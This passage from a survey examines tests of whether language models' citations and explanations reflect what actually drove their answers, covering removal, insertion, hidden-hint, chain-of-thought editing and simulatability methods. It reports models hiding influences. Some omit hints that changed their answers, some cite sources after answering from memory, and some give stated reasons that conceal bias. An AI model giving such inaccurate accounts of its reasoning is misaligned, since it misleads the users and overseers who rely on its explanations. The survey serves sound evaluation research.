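Each question in the experiments came with a database query that produces the correct answer, and Canedo used this query instead of a search program to build the subgraph. The subgraph contained the triples that the query passes through, called the answer path, and enough true facts about nearby entities to bring the total to 50 triples. On average, the answer path made up 23 of the 50.

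Canedo used two main prompts. The strict prompt instructs the model to answer "using only the provided facts", in a fixed format with a short answer and a list of the triples it used. The permissive prompt invites the model to combine the facts with its own knowledge and sets no format.

Each answer received an F1 score from 0 to 1 for how closely its words matched the correct answer. A separate score, "evidence faithfulness", is the share of cited triples that match a triple in the supplied subgraph, allowing for small differences in wording. This score measures whether the cited triples were in the prompt, not whether they influenced the answer. A model could answer from memory, copy any triple from the prompt and get a perfect evidence faithfulness score.

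In the first experiment, Canedo kept the answer path and replaced more and more of the surrounding triples with triples from an unrelated question. Canedo tested four of the six models, all with the strict prompt.

| Surrounding triples replaced | Answer F1 | Evidence faithfulness | Share of all triples that belong to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.579 | 0.914 | 100% |
| A quarter | 0.584 | 0.902 | 86% |
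| Half | 0.583 | 0.893 | 73% |
| All | 0.583 | 0.888 | 51% |

Replacing all of them, about half of the whole subgraph, changed F1 by only 0.003 before rounding. Evidence faithfulness fell slightly, which Canedo attributes to models citing irrelevant triples more often. But under Canedo's definition, even an irrelevant triple counts as a match if it was in the prompt, so the fall means that models cited more triples that were not in the prompt, unless the scoring program compared the citations with the original subgraph.

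The steady F1 could mean that the model picks out the answer path and ignores everything else, or that it ignores the whole subgraph and answers from memory. To distinguish these, Canedo replaced the entire subgraph with one from another question. With the permissive prompt, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231, so the models did depend on the supplied facts for many of the answers. The remaining score came almost entirely from memory, since F1 with the wrong subgraph was 0.551 on questions a model could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions it could not. In the first group, the models often didn't need the correct subgraph, and a triple cited from it could easily have been chosen after the model had reached its answer.

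With the strict prompt, the wrong subgraph lowered F1 from 0.579 to 0.005. The instruction may account for this larger drop, rather than greater dependence on the facts. When the prompt contained no facts, the models scored 0.035 under the strict instruction and 0.299 when asked to answer as best they could, so the strict instruction kept them from giving answers they could otherwise produce. Under the strict prompt, a model might recall an answer but give it only after finding a triple that agrees with it. Removing the triple would then change the output, even though the triple affected only whether the model gave the answer and was not the answer's source.

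The study has several limits. Every question that needs one or two links comes from the LC-QuAD 2.0 benchmark, and every question that needs three or more comes from QALD-10, so any difference between shorter and longer questions may be a difference between the benchmarks. The subgraphs were also much worse for the longer questions, containing the answer for only 16 of the 43 QALD-10 questions, compared with 76 of the 82 from LC-QuAD 2.0. The subgraph for a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried contained facts about Alexander von Humboldt and the racing driver Jenson Button.

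Canedo also never ran the permissive prompt without a graph, so the fall from 0.627 to 0.231 combines the loss of the right facts with any harm from the wrong ones. The strict and permissive prompts can't be compared fairly when the subgraph is correct, because the scoring program reads their answer formats differently. The permissive prompt scored 0.045 higher under one way of reading the answers, and the strict prompt scored 0.039 higher under another.

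### Removing parts of a path

Researchers can test whether a triple influenced an answer by removing it and asking the question again. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) does this with a knowledge graph that a language model builds from medical articles. For each question, the system finds the shortest path between the entities mentioned, turns the path into a paragraph, and uses the paragraph to retrieve articles and answer the question. It then removes one node, one link or one sub-path (usually a whole triple) at a time and records whether the answer changes. This test resembles the comprehensiveness measure, except that it checks for a different answer instead of a lower probability.

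One question describes a baby whose missing kidneys caused a lack of amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios), which caused underdeveloped lungs (pulmonary hypoplasia). The model had to classify this as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The right answer is "a sequence", because one defect led to the next, but the model chose "an association". The retrieved path went from pulmonary hypoplasia to high blood pressure in the newborn's lungs, and then to oligohydramnios.

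Removing the middle node changed the answer from "an association" to "a sequence". So did removing only the label of the link from that node to oligohydramnios. But removing that link together with oligohydramnios did not change the answer. The explanation shown to the user is that the high blood pressure had the biggest impact on the result.

Removing more of the path had less effect, which is odd. The first two removals leave incomplete statements, such as "pulmonary hypoplasia is risk factor for", whereas the third leaves a complete triple, so the model may have reacted to the broken text rather than to the missing information. A changed path can also lead the system to different articles, which could change the answer. Removing a random node from the path and then repairing the wording would help rule out both explanations.

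In *XGRAG* (2026), Li, Bladinieres and colleagues point out that KGRAG-Ex lacks a way to evaluate its explanations, and they propose one for their own similar system, which scores each node or link by how much the meaning of the answer changes without it. They check whether the high-scoring parts are also the closest in meaning to the answer. For example, if the answer is that two characters set off to wash clothes, the node "Clothes" counts as a correct explanation.

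This evaluation measures relevance instead of influence. A method that picked the parts most similar to the answer, without ever running the model, would get a perfect score. XGRAG's reported 14.81% improvement over an earlier method therefore isn't evidence that it is better at finding what influenced the model.

### Citations added after the answer

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, which its developer trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase from one of the model's answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase does not make the passage any more relevant to the question, so a model that cites it after the change is probably matching words. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but the model had not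 cited it before.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found lower rates in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they altered a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved to that passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of statements on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth based on web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

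They also show why such tests need a control. Wallat and colleagues report a rate of 55% for passages the model had already cited for another statement. Khan and Bhuyan repeated this variant and at first counted any citation of the altered passage, which gave rates of 79% to 90%. But the model cited those passages 100% of the time without the added words, because they had been chosen from the passages it cited. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the statement in question, the rates were 11% to 20%.

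Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. Their test supports only the narrower claim that a few added words can change which passage the model cites. The original citation of the article about Ledger may have been accurate. They acknowledge that the altered passage contains words from the answer, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

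Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replace a value in the model's answer, such as a date, with a false one everywhere it appears in the passages. For example, they might change the year a bridge opened from 1932 to 1957. The model is relying on the passages if it now answers "1957" and on memory if it still answers "1932".

Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory. Within one model family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which had about 15 billion parameters. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

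These rates depend on how far the new value is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of answers came from memory when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The model may fall back on its memory when a date is absurd. The test therefore shows how a model answers when the passages contradict its memory, but the model may have reached its answer differently when the passages agreed with its memory.

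Abbas and colleagues also tried an automatic checker that tests whether a passage supports a statement. It could not tell whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. They argue that no such checker can, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is a good argument for ordinary use, where the passages and the memory usually agree. But it doesn't explain this result, because the altered passages gave a different date from the remembered one, and a good checker should have detected the mismatch.

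The opposite problem, using a passage without citing it, may be more common. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) describes a similar test on 418 answers that each required more than one passage. Only 1.5% of the citations were to passages that had no influence on the answer, but 20.7% of the influential passages had no citation. The problem was worst for bridge passages, which connect one fact to the next. For a question about the language people speak on Corfu, the bridge would be a passage that places Corfu in Greece. Bridge passages influenced the answer in 76% of cases, but the models cited them in only 30%. A check for support would not catch the omission, because the passage that places Corfu in Greece does not state what language people speak there.

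### Estimating influence from random removals

Swapping values works only for facts with a value to swap. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, works with any text. It keeps the model's original response fixed, drops each sentence of the retrieved text with a probability of one half, and computes how probable the original response is given the sentences that remain. It does this 32 times with different random selections, then fits the formula

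$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of sentences, and $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. The probability of the original response is $f(v)$. The expression on the left converts this probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value, so that a simple sum can approximate it. The constant $b$ is the estimate with no sentences present, and $w_i$ is the influence score of sentence $i$. The fitting procedure assumes that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences and sets most of the scores to zero, so 32 runs can be enough even for a text of 98 sentences.

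Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the response fell. ContextCite did at least as well as rankings by attention, gradients or similarity in meaning. Attention came close to it for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini, so ranking by attention may work for one model but not another.

ContextCite can miss indirect influence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may get no source, because the model can derive the age from the first sentence. A passage that supports the answer can also get a low score if the model could have stated the fact without it. That low score is correct for a measure of influence, though it may surprise a user who expects a list of supporting sources.

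### When two sources state the same fact

Removal tests have the most trouble with repeated facts. Suppose passages A and B both give the year a small museum opened, and the model does not know it from training. Its answer might have these probabilities:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.88 |
| B only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.25 |

Removing passage A lowers the answer's probability by only 0.02, and so does removing passage B. Removing only one passage at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant. But removing both lowers the probability by 0.65, so the answer depends on the fact they share.

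One solution is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of a passage over the different situations in which it could be added. Adding A raises the probability by 0.63 when B is absent and by 0.02 when B is present, for an average of 0.325. B gets the same score, and the two scores add up to the full 0.65. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the Shapley value for a similar problem, in which every AI agent in a team has an identical copy and removing any one agent makes no difference.

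ContextCite's random removals also divide the credit between A and B. But its formula treats the effects of separate passages as additive, which they aren't here. A score of 0.325 for A would imply that removing A alone lowers the probability by 0.325, but it actually lowers it by 0.02. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the formula to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few of the random removals and checking whether the scores predict their effects.

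Repeated facts are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long reports, filings and papers in which annotators had marked where the answer was. For 19.5% of the questions in their main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared elsewhere. In one report, a chart and a sentence on page 7 both state that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections, and a chart and a sentence on page 34 repeat the figure.

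They then gave four models pages that contained such copies and covered the marked location. Of the answers that had been correct, 76% to 94% stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had found, only 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of the answers, depending on the model, covering the marked location alone would have wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact. These percentages are rough because they are based on 25 to 32 answers per model.

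Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on these pages with one of the models. A marked location with copies scored about a third as much as one without, and all the copies together scored about as much as a single location without copies. The credit was divided among the copies, as one would expect from the museum example.

Yuan and colleagues built a program to find the copies that need covering, but it found only about half of the pages with copies. Covering what it found still closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering all of them.

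Copies of a fact may be harder to recognise in a knowledge graph. The graph may contain one triple for "Corfu is a division of Greece" and another for "Greece contains Corfu", or a longer path may lead to the same entity. In KGRAG-Ex, a retrieved article may repeat a fact the system has removed from the path. The model's memory can also hold the fact, and no change to the prompt will remove it from there.

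If passages A and B state the same fact, masking either or both will not show which one the model used, Yuan and colleagues note. Researchers could put a false year in A, leave B unchanged, and see which year the model gives. That would show which passage the model follows when the two disagree, but not which one it used in the original prompt, where they agreed.

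## Tests of free-text explanations

Researchers can test a cited passage by removing it from the prompt. A free-text explanation is harder to test because it may rely on common knowledge that isn't in the input, or describe a step of reasoning. Researchers have to work out what the model would do if the explanation were accurate, and then check whether the model does it.

A model writes a chain-of-thought before its answer, so the chain-of-thought may have helped to produce the answer. An explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the answer, but it may still describe the model's reasons accurately.

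### Inserting a word

The simplest test changes the question slightly. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted words into a model's input and looked for cases where the answer changed. They expected the new explanation to mention the insertion. An explanation fails if

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad W \cap e' = \varnothing$$

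Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the input with the words $W$ inserted, $f$ gives the model's answer, and $e'$ is the explanation of the new answer. The second condition means that none of the inserted words appears in $e'$.

In one example from e-SNLI, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model labelled the pair neutral and explained that not all men are tall. When the hypothesis became "A tall person in a blue suit", the label changed to contradiction, which makes sense because the suit is black. But the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the colour.

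The models were versions of T5-base, a small language model. The worst result was on CoS-E, where insertions changed the answer to 67% of the questions, and the test found an unfaithful explanation for 88% of those, or 59% of all questions. This does not mean that 59% of the model's ordinary explanations were unfaithful, because Atanasova and colleagues tried many insertions per question and counted the question if any of them exposed a failure. Trying more would have raised the figure. They also tested the explanation of the edited question, not the original one. An inserted word can also change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely more on some other word. They expect this to be rare but did not check.

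A pass means even less, because a model could pass every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024, *The Probabilities Also Matter*). The test also ignores the size of an effect, so it counts a word that raises an option's probability from 49% to 51% but not one that raises it from 1% to 49%.

Their correlational counterfactual test fixes both problems. It measures the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before and after:

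$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

$P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after the insertion. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, of the distance between $P$ and $Q$ with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if not). A model whose explanations repeat the whole input scores no better than zero, because its mentions carry no information about which words mattered.

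Llama-2-70B's explanations were most faithful on ECQA by the older test, with only 24% failing, but the correlation measured by the newer test was 0.08 there, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI. The model had seen human ECQA explanations as examples, and its own were similarly wordy, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words mattered to its answer. XplainLLM's explanations cover the same questions and are more than three times as long as ECQA's, so the older test would probably overstate their faithfulness too.

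The correlation can also mislead, because it can fall when few insertions change the answer, even if the model explains itself equally well. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in 75 models. If a model mentions 80% of the inserted words that change its answer and 20% of those that don't, the correlation between changes and mentions is 0.60 when half of all insertions change the answer, 0.41 when one in ten does, and 0.15 when one in a hundred does. Such low rates are realistic, since only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer on one of the three benchmarks.

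Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed a score that combines the two mention rates and does not depend on how many insertions matter. Within each family of models, larger models scored better. But even a large model can fail badly on a single case. In one example, the premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. After "greyish" was inserted before "building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

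Smaller models still do poorly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found correlations near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B before special training.

None of these scores depends on what the explanation says about the inserted word, so an illogical explanation passes if it contains that word. Explanations that use a synonym instead fail even when they are sound.

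### Hidden hints

A hint towards an answer is a more realistic influence than a stray adjective. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes a well-known test by Turpin and colleagues (2023) that uses such hints. The prompt either suggests an answer or includes worked examples in which the right answer is always option A. If the hint changes the model's answer and the chain-of-thought does not mention the hint, the chain counts as unfaithful. In a simplified illustration, the prompt suggests the answer 3 to a model that normally calculates correctly that 3! = 6. The model then writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3, as if it had calculated the result.

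The usual score is the share of influenced answers for which the model acknowledges the hint:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{answers changed by the hint, with the hint mentioned}}{\text{all answers changed by the hint}}$$

Since 2025, this work has focused on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention influential cues much more often than other models do. But the rates vary widely between studies. Chen, Benton and colleagues (not the group behind XplainLLM) reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while *Lie to Me* (2026) reported 74.8%.

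*Lie to Me* offers three likely reasons for the gap. Its hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the judge model accepted a wider range of statements as an acknowledgement. Two of these are differences between the tests, so neither figure measures how honest DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is in general. Both studies show that it often leaves out a hint that changed its answer, about one time in four even at the higher acknowledgement rate.

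Omitting the hint is good evidence that a chain-of-thought is incomplete, but the steps it includes may still have helped produce the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain-of-thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint suggesting option A might lead a model to examine A first and find a good argument for it. That argument would then have helped produce the answer, though a reader would also want to know about the hint. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model may not recognise the hint as an influence, and so could not report it.

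The test also applies to fewer cases as new models appear. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it works only on models that fall for hints, and that newer models do so less often. When a model ignores the hint, the test gives no information about how the model explains its ordinary answers.

### Changing one concept at a time

People usually explain a decision by referring to things like a candidate's age or a patient's symptoms, rather than to single words. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations at this level. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked which of two applicants for a nursing job was better qualified, and over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations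 cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

To do this systematically, a second language model lists the concepts in a question and writes new versions that change or remove one concept each. The effect of a concept $C$ is

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{c' \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the set of alternative values for the concept, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the value changed from $c$ to $c'$, and $P(Y \mid x)$ is how often the model gives each answer. $D_{\text{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is zero if the change doesn't affect the answers and grows as they shift. A second number is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across a question's concepts.

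In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must say who is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect / mentions | GPT-4o: effect / mentions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect / mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
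| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| **Faithfulness score** | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and said that the question was ambiguous. When the men's wealth was removed, the question was no less ambiguous, but GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that training to avoid harmful answers made it cautious about social groups, and that its explanation left this out. A developer would learn more from which influences the explanations leave out than from the score. GPT-3.5 has the best score in the table, but its explanations didn't mention that it was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when he was rich.

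Claude's score of 0.45 is hard to interpret. All three of its effects round to 0.03, so its explanations have almost no differences to match. The statistical model also uses data from the other questions to steady its estimates, and the score may come mostly from that data.

Across 30 such questions, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, the averages were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The scores are too uncertain to rank the models, and all three models are now old. When two concepts are correlated, the method may also fail to show that the model used either, because it changes one while holding the other fixed.

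### Editing the chain-of-thought

If a model uses its chain-of-thought, changing the chain should sometimes change the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on a 175-billion-parameter model. They cut the chain short, reworded it, replaced it with rows of dots, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case, the answer depended on the written steps.

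To summarise the results for a task, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the chain the model had seen, and measured the area above the curve:

$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \big(1 - s(t)\big)\, dt$$

$s(t)$ is the share of answers that match the original when the model sees a fraction $t$ of the chain. The score is roughly the average share of answers that change. It was 0.44 for algebra problems but only 0.07 for OpenBookQA, or 0.15 with inserted mistakes. The model answered 82% of the OpenBookQA questions correctly without a chain and 84% with one.

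A low value means that the model's answer depended little on the text. Lanham and colleagues add that such text could still be an accurate account of the model's reasoning, though there is less reason to expect it. The rows of dots did not improve accuracy and rewording the chain made little difference, so the chain's benefit came from neither the extra computation nor information hidden in the wording.

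A changed answer shows that the model follows the text in front of it, including someone else's mistake, but doesn't prove that the chain of reasoning is faithful. Conversely, a model may ignore a mistake because it knows the right fact.

Dhaini and colleagues adapted the idea for one of their two automatic measures. They gave the model its own explanation as a passage and asked the question, then edited the passage to support a different option and asked again. An XplainLLM explanation would probably do well on this test, because it usually names the chosen option. But the test shows what a model does after reading an explanation, whereas XplainLLM explains an answer the model has already given without one.

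### Unlearning a step

Deleting a sentence from the chain leaves the fact in the model's parameters. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to remove it from there as well. They take one sentence of the chain at a time and retrain a copy of the model until the sentence's content words become less probable. The altered copy then answers the question with no chain-of-thought. The influence of step $i$ is

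$$\text{ff}_{\text{soft}}^{(i)} = p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)*})$$

$p(y \mid M)$ is the probability that the original model $M$ gives to its answer $y$, and $M^{(i)*}$ is the copy that has unlearned step $i$. The whole chain counts as faithful if unlearning any one step changes the answer.

The table gives the share of chains that passed on OpenBookQA, next to the share for which inserting a mistake changed the answer.

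| Model | Answer changed by unlearning a step | Answer changed by an inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 36% |
| Phi-3-mini | 46% | 38% |

So editing the text alone may miss chains that match what the model knows. But retraining can also damage a model, which may then change its answer by accident. Tutek and colleagues checked this with 20 other questions from the same benchmark, and Llama-3-8B kept its answer about 98% of the time. A typical chain has around five steps, so if each had a 2.3% chance of accidentally changing the answer, about 11% of chains would pass by accident, well short of 44%.

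The check is not quite strict enough, because unlearning a sentence about metals is more likely to disturb a question about spoons than one about clouds. A better control would unlearn a related fact that the chain did not mention. In one published example, the last step states the model's answer. Unlearning that sentence makes the answer less likely regardless of the reasoning, so the test should leave out conclusions.

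Tutek and colleagues treat the pass rate as a lower bound, because a chain can also fail when the unlearning did not work or when the model could reach the same answer another way. They also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the answer. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the steps' measured influence, so people would be poor at picking out the steps that affect the model's answer.

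### Comparing the answer with the explanation

Another approach leaves the question and the model unchanged. Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation. It uses Shapley values for both, turns them into shares, and compares the two lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

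Here, $a_j$ is the share of input token $j$ in producing the answer, and $e_j$ is its average share in producing the words of the explanation. CC-SHAP ranges from −1 to 1. In the invented question about Ana's milk, "milk", "fresh" and "Tuesday" might have shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in the answer, but 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in an explanation about cold and bacteria. CC-SHAP would then be 0.32. If the shares in the explanation were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, CC-SHAP would be 0.99.

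Scores were low. On e-SNLI, explanations written after the answer averaged 0.13 for the chat version of Llama-2-7B and −0.11 for the version without chat training. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) applied CC-SHAP and a hint test to Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models before and after compression, which stores the parameters less precisely. Compression lowered faithfulness by up to 3.9%. This loss is small, but a test result still applies only to the exact version of the model tested.

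Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and all the earlier tests measure self-consistency (whether a model's outputs fit together) rather than faithfulness. A model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes whose outputs happen to agree.

This objection is fair against anyone who claims to have verified the model's internal steps, but it goes too far when applied to tests that change the input. If adding "blue" changes the label, an explanation implying that "blue" made no difference is wrong about the model.

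The objection is stronger against CC-SHAP itself. An explanation such as "the day of the week made no difference" would draw heavily on the word "Tuesday". It could therefore get a high score for the model that relies on "Tuesday", where it is false, and a low score for a model that ignores the day, where it is true.

### Predicting what the model will do next

A person who understands why a model gave an answer should be better at predicting its answers to similar questions. This is called simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) evaluates an explanation by whether the predictions people draw from it are right, and whether it lets them predict the model's behaviour on inputs other than the original.

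Accuracy alone is misleading, because an observer can often guess the model's answer without any explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the difference in accuracy between predictions made with and without the explanation, divided by the largest gain possible. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%.

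One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its judgement. Five other language models then predicted its judgement of a second case that differed in one or two features. The explanations improved these predictions for every model tested, with an NSG of between 11% and 37%. This is the best evidence on recent models, and it is moderately encouraging.

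Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved despite that principle, evidently because of the victims' sex.

An explanation may also improve prediction without reflecting self-knowledge, since one that repeats ordinary medical knowledge will help predict any model that uses such knowledge. To measure this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other four families. Models therefore seem to have some special knowledge of themselves, but explanations from other models gave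 most of the benefit.

The results cover yes-or-no style decisions about people described by a short list of features, where the models had little incentive to conceal their reasoning. They are also averages across tasks, and the NSG was only 6% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, study a language model that explains the decisions of a separate model playing a computer game, a setup closer to XplainLLM's. Their system splits a draft explanation into claims and tests each one on the player. To test the claim that the player made a pickaxe to get iron, for example, the system can remove the iron-related features from the game state and check whether the player does something else. It then drops or rewrites the claims that fail.

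A judge model then used the finished explanations to predict the player's moves in altered situations. It was right 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best alternative method and 18% when the language model reflected on its draft without testing it. Kim and colleagues also warn against using familiar benchmarks, because a predictor can succeed on them by knowing the task instead of the model. This concern could apply to CommonsenseQA, which is also a familiar benchmark.

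### Two tests for an XplainLLM explanation

Chen and colleagues conclude that XplainLLM "grounds explanations in reasoning behavior". Researchers cannot check this claim with several of the tests above. The explained model never reads the explanation, so editing the text cannot affect its answer. CC-SHAP would have to compare one model's answer with another model's words. The tests that involve inserting words and predicting new answers are still possible. Chen and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could rebuild the combined language model and graph network and run both tests.

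The insertion test could go as follows:

1. Take several hundred test questions, including ones that the combination answers wrongly, and record the probabilities of all five options.
2. Insert a natural-sounding adjective or adverb into each question. The question about the quiet person might become one about a person whose eyes are "slowly" moving.
3. Run the whole system again, from the concept search to the explanation writer, and calculate the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities.
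4. Record whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word, and whether the word or a close neighbour in ConceptNet is among the top five reason-elements.
5. Calculate the correlation between distance and mentions, once for the explanations and once for the lists.
6. Have the writer explain the same answers again with reason-elements from unrelated questions, and recalculate the correlation for the explanations.

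The last step is necessary because the writer also sees the question. If "slowly" changes the answer from "reading" to "fall asleep", any capable writer will guess that the word mattered. A high correlation in step 5 would then reflect the writer's guess, and the correlation in step 6 would be just as high. Only the difference between the two correlations is evidence that the reason-elements carried information about the explained model. If the lists follow the effects but the explanations don't, the problem is in the writer. If the lists don't follow them either, the ranking is the first thing to suspect, though the cause may also be that some inserted words have no useful match in ConceptNet.

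The second test measures simulatability:

1. Write a few variants of each question that change one or two facts, such as closed eyes instead of moving ones, and keep the same options.
2. Run the combination on the variants to get its actual answers.
3. Show several predictor models the original question, the combination's answer to it and one variant, and have them predict the answer to the variant.
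4. Repeat this with the XplainLLM explanation added, and again with an explanation that the same writer produced from the question and answer alone, without any reason-elements.
5. Calculate NSG for both kinds of explanation, with separate figures for the variants that the combination gets wrong.

The separate figures matter because a predictor with common sense can guess most of the right answers without help, but predicting the mistakes requires knowledge of this particular model.

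Suppose the predictors are right 70% of the time with no explanation, 79% with the explanation that lacks reason-elements, and 80% with XplainLLM's. XplainLLM's NSG would be 33%, respectable compared with the figures for recent models, but the writer would have achieved 30% knowing nothing about the explained model except its answer. A model that explains itself may have some inside knowledge, whereas XplainLLM's writer has only the answer and an ordered list of concepts. In this example, the list would add one percentage point of accuracy.

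## Whether the tests agree and whether training improves faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank ran several faithfulness tests on the same explanations and often got conflicting results. When the results of two tests conflict, at least one test may be wrong, or the tests may be measuring different things. To find out which tests work, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know.

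### Planting the reason

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) plants false facts in copies of a model to create pairs of explanations in which one should be more faithful than the other. One copy learns that the singer Rihanna is a lawyer, and another learns that she is a researcher. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. For the first copy, "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" should be more faithful than "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer", so a good test should give it a higher score.

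They rate each test by how often it does this:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{(u, v) \in Z} d(u, v)$$

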